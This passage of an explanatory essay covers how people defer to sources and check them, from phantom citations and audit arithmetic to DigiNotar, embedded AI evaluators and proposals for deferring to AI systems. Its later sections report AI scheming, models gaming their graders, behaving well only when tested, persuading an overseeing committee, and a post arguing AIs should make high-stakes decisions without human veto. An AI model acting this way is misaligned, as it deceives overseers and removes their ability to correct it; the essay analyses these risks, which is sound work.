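Those 43 authors did not necessarily copy one another. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study which found that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals and keywords. Two people who ask a chatbot similar questions could therefore each get a reference to the same nonexistent paper. To a reader, one kind of model repeating a mistake looks like two researchers finding the same source independently.

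People also spread phantom references without AI. According to *The mystery of the phantom reference*, the publisher Elsevier once made up an article to show authors how to format a reference, and nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science database cite it.

A false claim can quickly get from a preprint server into chatbots' answers. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, and her team invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints about it. The preprints thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the whole paper was made up. By that April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "relatively rare" and Google's Gemini was explaining its cause. ChatGPT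 was telling users whether their symptoms fitted.

Some scientists also cited the preprints. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that one paper citing them appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. The paper's authors can't have read the preprints carefully, but this doesn't show that they found them through a chatbot.

Williamson and Osmanovic Thunström could expose these errors because each knew for certain that the thing didn't exist, which most readers wouldn't know. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn invented references from papers in their training data. This seems likely, although the study didn't measure it. Newer models that search the web make fewer of these mistakes, but their searches can find entries that earlier mistakes created.

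An invented reference doesn't make the sentence it supports false, and by August 2025 well under 1% of references in three of the four collections were invented. Citing real papers for claims they don't make may do more harm, and Zhao and colleagues consider it the more common problem. Greenberg found such citations in the myositis papers, and looking up the title won't reveal them.

### When deference speeds up the correction

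Most people who taught that humans have 48 chromosomes had never counted them, and neither had most of those who switched to 46. Charles Ford and John Hamerton confirmed the new number in testicular cells before the end of 1956, and Hsu and his mentor published a correction in 1957. Within a few years biologists had accepted 46 almost without dissent. Knowing the normal number made it easier to recognise an extra chromosome, which French researchers had reported in children with Down syndrome by early 1959.

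Teachers and doctors accepted the human chromosome count of 46 on the word of a few laboratories. If each of them had insisted on counting first, the change would have taken far longer. Many would have used the old methods, and some would have found 48 again.

The line of doctors shows the same benefit. Suppose a cascade has formed, and then someone publishes the result of a test that is right 90% of the time. If the result goes against the cascade, the odds favour the other treatment by about 3 to 1, too strongly for any one doctor's private evidence to outweigh. So every later doctor switches at once, and the chance that the profession has the wrong treatment falls from 25% to 10%. Doctors who trusted only their own evidence would still choose the worse treatment 30% of the time.

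The same readiness to switch also spreads bad revisions. In about three-quarters of the cases where the doctors are wrong after the test, they had the right treatment and abandoned it because of the test. Deference therefore helps only if the new finding is better supported than the old belief. Biologists had good reason to think it was in 1956, since a second laboratory had confirmed the count in a different tissue.

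The finding also has to reach the sources that people defer to. All six papers that weakened the beta amyloid claim had been in print for about 12 years when Greenberg studied them, but specialists relied on reviews that left them out. Similarly, Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged for invented references remained uncorrected, so a reader who trusts the journals will go on trusting those references.

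## Which checks keep an accepted source correctable

For more than 30 years, biologists had no routine for recounting human chromosomes, and they corrected the accepted number only when two of them tried a better method. A hospital that relies on a company's automated readings of heart tracings can plan its checks in advance. The table groups these checks by what they examine.

| Object of the check | Example | What it can miss |
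|---|---|---|
| One claim | A cardiologist rereads a patient's tracing without seeing the first reading | Errors in all the other tracings |
| A sample of claims | Cardiologists reread 5% of tracings, chosen at random | Rare errors, and errors that cardiologists make too |
| The method | An inspector looks at how the company built and tested its program | A normal-looking procedure that rests on a false belief |
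| The source's incentives | The hospital asks whether the company earns more when it finds disease | Honest mistakes |

Rereading a tracing helps only the patient it came from, so everyone else who defers has to rely on the other checks, which give evidence about readings that nobody has reread. Inspecting the method helps least when a whole field shares a mistake. For example, biologists who discarded cells with fewer than 48 chromosomes were following normal practice, so an inspector from the same field would probably have approved their method.

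### Auditing a random sample

Suppose the company gains 1 unit whenever it passes off a guess as a proper reading, and loses 20 if an auditor finds out. Auditors recognise 90% of the false readings they examine. If they examine a share *a* of all readings, picked at random, a false reading costs the company on average:

*a* × 0.9 × 20 = 18*a*

Cheating stops being worthwhile once the expected penalty exceeds the gain of 1, so auditors need to examine only about 5.6% of readings. If the penalty were 2 instead of 20, they would need to examine 56%. If it were below about 1.1, even examining every reading wouldn't deter the company. The selection also has to be unpredictable, since a company that knows which readings the auditors will pick can report those honestly and guess the rest.

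In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested how audits affected more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. A project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. When the government told some villages that an audit was certain, the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. A good deal of money still disappeared, as the formula predicts if auditors often miss the evidence or penalties rarely follow.

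Audits can reveal honest mistakes, though they can't deter them. Suppose an update makes a reliable program wrong on one reading in 10. A hospital that has stopped checking won't notice. If it rereads 50 of its next 1,000 tracings, it has a 99.5% chance of including at least one error. If the program were wrong only once in 1,000 readings, the same sample would probably contain no errors. Small audits are therefore good at detecting that a source has become much worse, but poor at measuring the error rate of one that is nearly perfect.

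### Two checkers with the same blind spot

If each of two checkers misses 5% of errors, and they are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now suppose 1% of errors are invisible to both, perhaps because the checkers trained at the same hospital. Each still misses 5% overall, so each misses 4 of the other 99 errors in every 100, or about 4.04% of them. The share that gets past both is:

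0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² ≈ 0.0116

That is about 1.2%, more than four times the figure for independent checkers. The table shows what happens when the hospital hires someone else.

| Checkers | Errors that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| One who misses 5% | 5% |
| Two who each miss 5%, independently | 0.25% |
| Two who each miss 5%, with the shared blind spot | 1.16% |
| Three who each miss 5%, with the shared blind spot | 1.01% |
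| One who misses 5% and one who misses 20%, independently | 1.00% |

A third checker with the same training barely helps, because they tend to miss the same errors. The hospital would do better to pair the first checker with someone who is four times as likely to miss an error, provided that person misses different ones. The Lean checker likewise had the same bug as the official kernel, because its author had copied part of the kernel's code.

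### New data and planted errors

Repeating a study is one way to look for errors a source has overlooked. Rerunning the original analysis can catch arithmetic errors, but it reuses any faulty data, so scientists usually use *replication* to mean a new study with new data. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, which would be unlikely if there were no real effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. Some of the failures may be due to chance or to differences in how the teams ran the studies, but the findings gave readers reason to be more cautious about other papers in those journals, including those nobody had repeated.

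A test with known answers is quicker. A hospital can include, unannounced, 20 tracings from patients whose diagnosis later became certain and see how many the company gets right. The same method can test people whose job is to check. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried fake explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Counting confiscated items could not have revealed this failure rate, because nobody knows how many items the screeners missed.

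The test must look like ordinary work to the people or systems taking it. A screener who recognises an investigator will check more carefully, and an AI model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

### DigiNotar

A browser that connects to Gmail needs assurance that the computer it reaches belongs to Google. The site provides a *certificate*, which is a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key and is signed by a company called a *certificate authority*. The browser can verify the signature, but it has to rely on the authority for the claim that the key belongs to Google. Browser makers decide which authorities to accept. In 2011 nearly any accepted authority could sign a certificate for any site, so a Gmail user in Tehran depended on the honesty and competence of companies they had never heard of.

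One of these was DigiNotar, a Dutch company with about 50 employees. An intruder broke into its systems in mid-June 2011. Fox-IT, the security firm that later investigated, found that DigiNotar noticed the break-in on June 19 but didn't stop it. According to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*, the intruder issued the first false certificate on July 10, and investigators eventually found 531. Someone used a false Google certificate to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran, affecting 298,140 internet addresses.

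The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, complained in *Operation Black Tulip* that DigiNotar didn't immediately tell its customers or the government about the theft of certificates. In late August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was rejecting Google's certificate. Chrome rejected it because the browser came with a short list of the authorities Google used for its own sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor* reports that DigiNotar publicly acknowledged the theft only after Google users had been attacked. Browser makers then stopped accepting its certificates, the Dutch government took over its systems, and it was bankrupt by September 20.

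DigiNotar had passed its outside audits, but Fox-IT found that a single weak password could give access to all its certificate servers, and that the servers it examined had no antivirus software. SecurityWeek reports that the intruder controlled all eight certificate servers and altered the log files, so the company's own records were little help in finding any false certificates that were still undiscovered.

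The severity of the penalty may have encouraged DigiNotar to stay silent. Suppose a company would lose 20 units if a break-in were discovered, and it puts the chance of discovery at 25%. Its average loss from staying silent is 5 units, so reporting is in its own interest only if it would lose less than 5 by doing so. A large penalty that deters cheating can therefore also deter companies from confessing, unless they are sure that confessing promptly will bring milder treatment.

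### Public certificate logs

The main response was to make certificates public. In 2013, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper of Google published a design for this called Certificate Transparency. Authorities send new certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include them. Since 2018, Chrome has refused new certificates without such promises. Site owners can search the logs for certificates in their site's name that they never requested.

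An intruder could alter DigiNotar's private logs without anyone noticing. Public logs prevent this by using *hashes*, short fingerprints that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The log's operator:

1. calculates a hash of each certificate;
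2. combines the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D;
3. combines those two hashes and hashes the result, which gives one hash for the whole log.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone who has C can compute the rest and check the result against the log's published hash. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the size of the log it can cover, so 30 are enough for a billion certificates. A similar calculation shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. If the operator had removed or changed an entry, the hashes wouldn't match.

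An operator could still show different versions of a log to different people. Chrome makes this harder by requiring promises from at least two separate log operators, and people can check for it by comparing the hashes they have received.

Public certificate logs don't stop an authority from signing a false certificate, and they are useful only if somebody reads them. In September 2015 Google found certificates in the logs for its own sites that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued them. It blamed internal testing and said it had found 23 such certificates. Google's engineers quickly found more in the logs. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 for real sites and 2,458 for names that nobody had registered. After finding further problems, Google later stopped accepting Symantec's certificates in Chrome. The logs let outsiders check Symantec's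 account of its mistakes against a record it couldn't change, whereas in the DigiNotar case they had to wait for a victim to notice something odd.

### When checks become rituals

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that many audits had become "rituals of verification". Auditors often can't judge a complex organisation's work directly, so they check whether it has a system for checking itself. The organisation responds by producing records that are easy to audit. The audit reassures people but may reveal little about whether the work is good, and when something goes wrong, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

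Power's criticism fits DigiNotar's audits well. How strongly a pass indicates that a company is sound depends on how often unsound companies also pass. If 98% of sound companies and 90% of unsound ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a company is sound by only 98/90, or about 1.09. The pass rate alone can't distinguish such an audit from a good one in an industry where most companies are sound. Planting errors and counting how many the auditor catches can reveal the difference, since an auditor who misses most of them is providing reassurance without evidence.

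The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a related complaint in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that constant demands to meet targets and complete paperwork take professionals away from their real work, and can damage the trust those demands are supposed to restore. She compared this to repeatedly pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing. She still wanted accountability, but through independent people with enough time and experience to judge the work itself.

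*The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), an experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, supports part of her complaint. One participant decided how much money to pass to another, who could first set a minimum. Participants who faced a minimum passed on less, on average, than those whose partners set none, and many said they had felt distrusted. A hospital that rereads all of one cardiologist's work out of suspicion may get a similar reaction.

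O'Neill's objection is much weaker against random audits of finished work than against checks that require professionals to document everything they do. Being picked at random doesn't imply suspicion, and the audits need no extra paperwork because the auditors reread tracings that cardiologists have already read. Certificate authorities likewise only have to send each certificate to the logs, which a computer does automatically.

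### Who checks the checker

An auditor can be careless or corrupt, so audits need checking too. The chain of checks doesn't have to go on forever, because later checks can be simpler than earlier ones. Deciding whether Symantec was a careful company took years of experience, whereas a computer can compare two hashes in a fraction of a second. When thousands of people can do the comparison with different software, a false record has to get past all of them. The last check can still fail, but nobody has to trust any one person who runs it. Machine-checked proofs have the same advantage.

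People who rely on a source often can't repeat the checks on it themselves. Only a few people can judge a cardiologist's reading of a test, and a factory inspection happens once. In such cases, it matters more who chooses and pays the checkers.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The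 researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

Outsiders can't repeat most checks on an AI company because its unreleased models, training data and internal records are private. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access close to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that much of the evidence about safety is too sensitive to publish, so METR will examine it and publish reasoned conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

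Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model isn't enough, because some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally. Assessors therefore also need to check the company's methods.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the terms OpenAI gave the two organizations. The table compares these with the terms Anthropic announced for METR.

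| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected evaluations |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports, with limits on using what employees say | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about internal-only models |
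| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three assessors may tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. METR may also say whether it thinks a redaction at Anthropic is justified. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, a second reader but one inside the organisation.

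OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce warns that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to match Anthropic. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit if Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks arise before release.

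OpenAI also allows Apollo Research to publish information from its conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but also gives it some control over embarrassing testimony. Apollo Research can at least tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

### What the public can verify

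METR has wide access to evidence that outsiders can't see. In November METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas its October announcement had limited redactions to narrow categories.

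A committee of the British parliament asked for the full version of METR's report. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the missing material could help other developers move faster, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that commercial secrecy is a reason for not publishing the material but not for withholding a confidential copy from the committee, and asked for one by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

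The access has still helped METR correct what Anthropic tells the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. A private version of that report added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2, and METR calculated from one of its main indicators that it was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to publish a revised version.

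Critics doubt that METR can be an effective check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies' employees, that it shares a building with some of them, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR acknowledged some of this pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, saying that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested and led it to leave out some claims. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, so it isn't simply compliant, but readers can't tell how much stronger the criticism would have been from an assessor that didn't depend on the company.

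The arrangements lack most of the protections that the researchers introduced in Gujarat. The companies choose their assessors, and nobody routinely sends a second team to repeat part of the work. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, while Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators.

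The four assessors at OpenAI each have a different task, so they don't provide four checks on the same claim. Goodfire, for example, mainly helps OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside their models. METR has a role at both companies, which helps it compare them, but any blind spot it has will affect what the public learns about both.

Assessors disagree about what to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies make specific safety claims and that assessors try to confirm or refute them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early for this to be the main task because companies' current claims are too vague to test. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) recommends that assessors investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the assessors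 as well as the companies. The two approaches are compatible, since a company could make more precise claims and let assessors publish the evidence for them. But other scientists can judge the assessors only if the evidence is public, and most of the best evidence in the November assessment was not published.

### Checkers who lose the skill

Checking takes practice, and people who rely on a good source get less of it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious growths during colonoscopies. Their 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compares 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors did without the system, some before its introduction and some after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

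The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors who had used AI with doctors who hadn't, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain part of the drop. But the drop is hard to dismiss, because the doctors were experienced and it appeared within months.

Other people may never learn the skill of checking a source. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks using an unfamiliar code library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, programmers who'd had the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding mistakes in code, the skill they would need to check an AI system's work. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write everything, so the result depends on how people use such tools.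 The quiz came straight after a short session, so it doesn't measure how programmers would compare after a year.

The earlier audit becomes weaker if auditors lose skill. If they recognise only 30% of false readings instead of 90%, they need to examine about 17% of readings to deter the company instead of 5.6%. The loss of skill can also make a program seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a program is wrong on 10% of tracings. Auditors who catch 90% of errors will find 9 errors in every 100 tracings, and auditors who catch 30% will find 3. A hospital that sees the number fall from 9 to 3 can't tell from the audit whether the program has improved or its auditors have become worse.

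The hospital can settle this by planting errors. If it adds 20 tracings with readings it knows to be wrong, the better auditors will find about 18 and the worse ones about 6. It can then give the worse ones more practice, for instance by having them read some tracings before they see the program's answer. Reading this way takes longer, and someone has to pay for the extra time even in years when the program makes hardly any mistakes.

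## Relying on AI systems for work that people cannot check

A hospital can plant 20 wrong readings among its tracings because it already knows the right diagnoses. Nobody could do the same for a question like "How should an AI company handle the risks from its own systems?" People can't look up the answer, can't try several strategies and compare the results, and may never agree on whether the chosen one worked. Long-range forecasts pose a similar problem because the outcome comes too late to help anyone who has to act now. In philosophy and other conceptual work, even a much longer review often doesn't settle whether an argument is right.

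Checking can also take as long as doing the work. A person may need years to learn enough to judge a three-year research programme in a confused field, whereas anyone can quickly check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. Lange advises people not to defer to a system on questions outside the domain in which someone has validated it, which would rule out relying on AI for nearly all such research. Redwood Research's 2026 post *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers how developers might rely on AI for it anyway.

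### Full and partial deference

In this post, deference covers actions as well as beliefs. Under *full deference*, AI systems do nearly all the work of building better successors, dealing with outside dangers such as rival projects, and choosing a strategy. People trust the systems with everything and have no safeguards that would hold if the systems were seeking power. Under *partial deference*, a company might let the systems settle conceptual questions while people still choose the strategy. The company would also keep safeguards that would stop some kinds of misbehaviour but not the worst. A company can also defer on some tasks and not on others, and the author expects this selective deference to matter well before full deference does.

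The author thinks companies will be at a growing disadvantage if they don't defer to AI systems, because people who check everything will fall behind people who don't. If there is little time, full deference is probably the best strategy, though the post doesn't argue for this and calls the risks huge. Having more time would be far better. The author would defer only to systems slightly more capable than the job requires, since these are easier to oversee and less likely to be *scheming* (pretending to share their developers' aims while waiting for a chance to pursue others).

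The post recommends an action, which can be reasonable even when the corresponding belief isn't. The author says it could even make sense to defer to systems that are probably scheming if very little time is left. Similarly, someone lost in a blizzard may sensibly follow a stranger without good reason to believe the stranger knows the way.

The post is mostly about what a system would need besides not scheming. The system would need good judgement in fields with little feedback, and it would have to try hard even when nobody could tell whether it had. A system can fail to try without being hostile, just as a consultant who means the client no harm can write a polished strategy report without thinking much about whether the strategy would work.

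The author suggests aiming for AI systems that match the best human experts. These experts disagree sharply about AI risk, which might suggest that their judgement isn't good enough either. The author replies that several well-known researchers with very different views would each be good enough, and that choosing a worse one might make the work five times slower but not ruin it. Human researchers would face the same disagreements. This counters the case for leaving the work to them, but it doesn't show that either they or AI systems would succeed.

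### The Basin of Good Deference

The first system needn't be excellent if it can build better successors. The author says a system is in the *Basin of Good Deference* if it is trustworthy, wise and competent enough to build successors that are more so, without causing a catastrophe on the way. The basin is like a bowl, where a ball released anywhere inside rolls towards the bottom but one released just outside the rim rolls away.

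A made-up formula shows how this could work. Suppose a system that gets a share *e* of its important decisions wrong builds a successor that gets 2*e*² of them wrong, up to a maximum of 100%. The table follows two systems whose error rates start ten percentage points apart.

| Generation | First system wrong 45% of the time | First system wrong 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 2 | 41% | 61% |
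| 3 | 33% | 73% |
| 4 | 22% | 100% |
| 5 | 9% | 100% |

The edge of this basin is at 50%. A rather poor first system is good enough, but its developers have to know which side of the edge it is on, and a test with a ten-point margin of error is too imprecise to show this. Nobody knows whether real systems have such an edge or, if they do, where it is.

The author is "pretty confident that something like this is real" but is unsure how the basin works, and worries more that it will be very hard to get into. Making successors more trustworthy is itself open-ended work that people can't check well. The basin therefore lowers the standard the first system has to meet, but gives no evidence that a particular system meets it. Asking the system whether it does would again mean relying on a source to vouch for itself.

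Successors also have to become more trustworthy as fast as they become more capable. The extra effort this takes could be negligible, or ten times the effort that goes into capability. The author guesses that, after a good start, the systems would have a high chance (">90%?") of managing the risks with about a month's lead over the dangers, but gives no calculation to support the figure. If a good start were 50% likely, the overall chance of success by this route would be more than 45%. The author thinks it unlikely that people will ever be justifiably very confident that full deference would go well.

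### From checkable work to uncheckable work

People who defer on uncheckable work have to rely mainly on how the system behaves on work they can check. Studying a system's internal workings might help, but people would first have to show that their methods for doing so work, using cases they can check. The argument for deferring then looks like this:

1. The system does well on tasks that people can check.
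2. The people who check those tasks judge them correctly.
3. The system would have done as well if it hadn't expected a check.
4. Uncheckable tasks need the same abilities, and the system would use them as willingly.
5. Nothing important changes when the system works for longer and on a larger scale.
6. So the system will do well on tasks that people can't check.

The easiest premise to establish is that an AI system does well on checkable tasks, but this alone is weak evidence that it will do well on uncheckable ones. A system can pass the tests whether or not its good work carries over to uncheckable tasks, so a pass barely changes the odds that it does. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that Claude is extraordinarily good at mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can reject every wrong step. It is much weaker evidence that Claude would choose a good research strategy, because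 no program rejects bad strategies. AI companies also have more reason to improve work that customers can check quickly.

If biologists in 1950 had trained a system to count human chromosomes, they would have rewarded it for answering 48, the accepted but incorrect number. They would then have tested it, found that it answered 48, and concluded that it was reliable. More tests by the same people wouldn't have revealed the error.

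Redwood Research suggests looking for such problems by making the checking worse on purpose. Developers could train a system using hurried or less expert judges and then test it with much better ones. In the chromosome example, people using the old method would grade the system's answers in training, and people using Tjio and Levan's method would grade them in the test. If the system answered 48 instead of the correct 46, it would have learned to agree with its graders rather than to count.

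Developers could vary task length in the same way. Suppose two systems train only on tasks that take an hour to check, and both do 95% of them well. On tasks that take a week to check, one does 93% well and the other 70%. The first is clearly the better choice for a task that would take a year to check, though its performance might still collapse between a week and a year. Ideally, developers would have a graph that predicts behaviour on hard tasks from the quality of the checking in training. The author doesn't expect the results to be that tidy.

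Late snapshots of o3 did what they believed their grader rewarded. The author thinks developers should be able to detect simple cases of this by giving a system an easy way to score well that its users plainly wouldn't want it to use. A system that works out the best tests people could devise, and behaves well only when it might be facing one of them, is much harder to detect because it would pass all of those tests.

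**Using the same abilities.** To test this premise, developers need tasks that resemble the uncheckable work but turn out to have answers. The post suggests several:

- **Forecasting.** Developers never train the system to forecast, then give it ample resources and ask for forecasts whose outcomes they can learn. A system that had practised might have picked up tricks that work only for forecasts.
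- **A mature field.** People have done a great deal of work on string theory, so they can judge new work on it better than work in a young field. Developers could remove that work from the training data and see how far the system gets alone.
- **Unpublished research.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two groups that study risks from AI, have conceptual work they never published. Developers could see whether a system reproduces or improves on it.

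Good forecasts would be the most convincing of these results, because they can be checked against what happens. A system that reproduces an institute's unpublished conclusions has shown that it can reason as those researchers do, but the researchers may be wrong. All three tests also become less informative with use. If developers keep adjusting a system until it does well on one test, they need a sufficiently different one to find out whether the system has really improved.

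Employers make a similar inference about people when they promote someone who did well on small projects with clear results to a job where results are slow and ambiguous. This often works. But employers have long experience of which human abilities go together, and much less experience with AI systems, whose abilities may combine in ways that no person's do.

The author imagines up to hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI system working for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. The copies might talk one another into strange beliefs, or their aims might drift. Developers could first run a trial a fifth as long as the planned work, so the system would have to keep behaving well for only five times as long as they had observed. But a two-month trial at that speed would produce about eight years of work from each copy, and someone would have to judge it. The author therefore considers the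 length of the work a smaller problem than checking it.

The author expects such tests to help developers improve their systems but not to give much assurance, especially if developers have only a few months. Still, good results on the forecasting and weak-judge tests would be much better evidence than another high benchmark score, because a system whose good work didn't carry over would probably fail those tests.

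### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Developers with good test results would still have to decide what to hand over to AI systems. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they rely on an AI system not to do them serious harm, although it could if it chose to. They hand over decisions when the system makes the choices in practice, even if a person still approves each one.

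People can trust an AI system without letting it make important decisions. Similarly, a charity's board might trust a candidate for chief executive never to lie to it or resist being fired, but the candidate might like taking risks that the board doesn't. The board can then be right not to let them run the charity. Handing over decisions to a system without trusting it is harder to imagine, since other people or systems would have to be able to reliably stop it from doing harm while it made the important choices.

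The draft also describes a child king who always follows his Grand Vizier's advice. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the Vizier's mind rather than the king's, so by this test the king has handed over his decisions to the Vizier.

The test misclassifies some advisers. Suppose the Vizier always recommends what the king would choose after a month's thought. The king still accepts every recommendation, and the outsider can still predict a war by studying the Vizier. But if the king came to want peace, this Vizier would recommend peace, whereas a Vizier with his own plans would keep recommending war. A more useful test is whether the decisions would change if the king wanted something different. A record of perfect agreement can't show this, because either Vizier could have the same record.

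Whether the king has also handed over trust depends on what the Vizier could do if the king refused his advice. An army that obeys only the king gives him some protection, but he has to know when to use it, and the Vizier may be his only source of information about the kingdom. One reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggested calling this kind of dependence "epistemic handoff". A president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on an AI system's briefings may have handed over more than it appears.

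In the AI 2027 scenario, a committee stops objecting to its AI system's decisions because, each time it objected, the system patiently explained why the committee was wrong and the members came to agree. They would have come to agree whether the system was right or merely persuasive, so their change of mind is weak evidence that the system was right. The same was true for the patient who watched two doctors argue.

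Another reader found the distinction hard to draw. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but few people would say the shareholders have handed over trust to them. This reader would rather ask how much oversight there is, and whether power lies with one system or with many that compete. For a particular company, it is easier to answer these questions than to say whether the company has handed over trust, which is a matter of degree.

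The draft predicts that companies and governments will trust AI systems too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. There could then be a period when AI systems are powerful enough to seize control, while people still slow them down on problems the systems could solve. This prediction is tentative, and the example of the charity's board shows why such a period might be sensible.

### The case for letting AI systems decide

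*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a personal guest post for the newsletter of the research group Forethought, goes much further than Redwood Research. It argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. The systems should keep reflecting on moral questions and revise their values when they find good reasons to. According to the post, they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. They might also avoid moral errors that people would make without noticing, such as ignoring the suffering of wild animals or conscious AI systems.

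Before people hand decisions over to AI systems, they should have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming. The systems should also be good at philosophy, unwilling to lock in their current values, consistent in their preferences and intelligent enough for the decisions they will make. They should first have made good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then have advised people on high-stakes decisions.

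Running a company is a poor test of moral judgement because its main results, such as profits, are easy to measure. Bentham's Bulldog proposes testing philosophical ability with surveys of professional philosophers and special benchmarks. But philosophers disagree about which moral views are right, so a survey might only identify the system whose arguments they like best. If morality is a cognitive island, as Nguyen suspects, developers with a serious moral blind spot would probably choose a system that shares it.

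Letting people veto the system's decisions would be a compromise, but Bentham's Bulldog objects that a beginner with a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make his play worse. This is the track-record argument for preemption again. It works for chess because thousands of games have shown who is better, but nobody has a comparable record of moral decisions.

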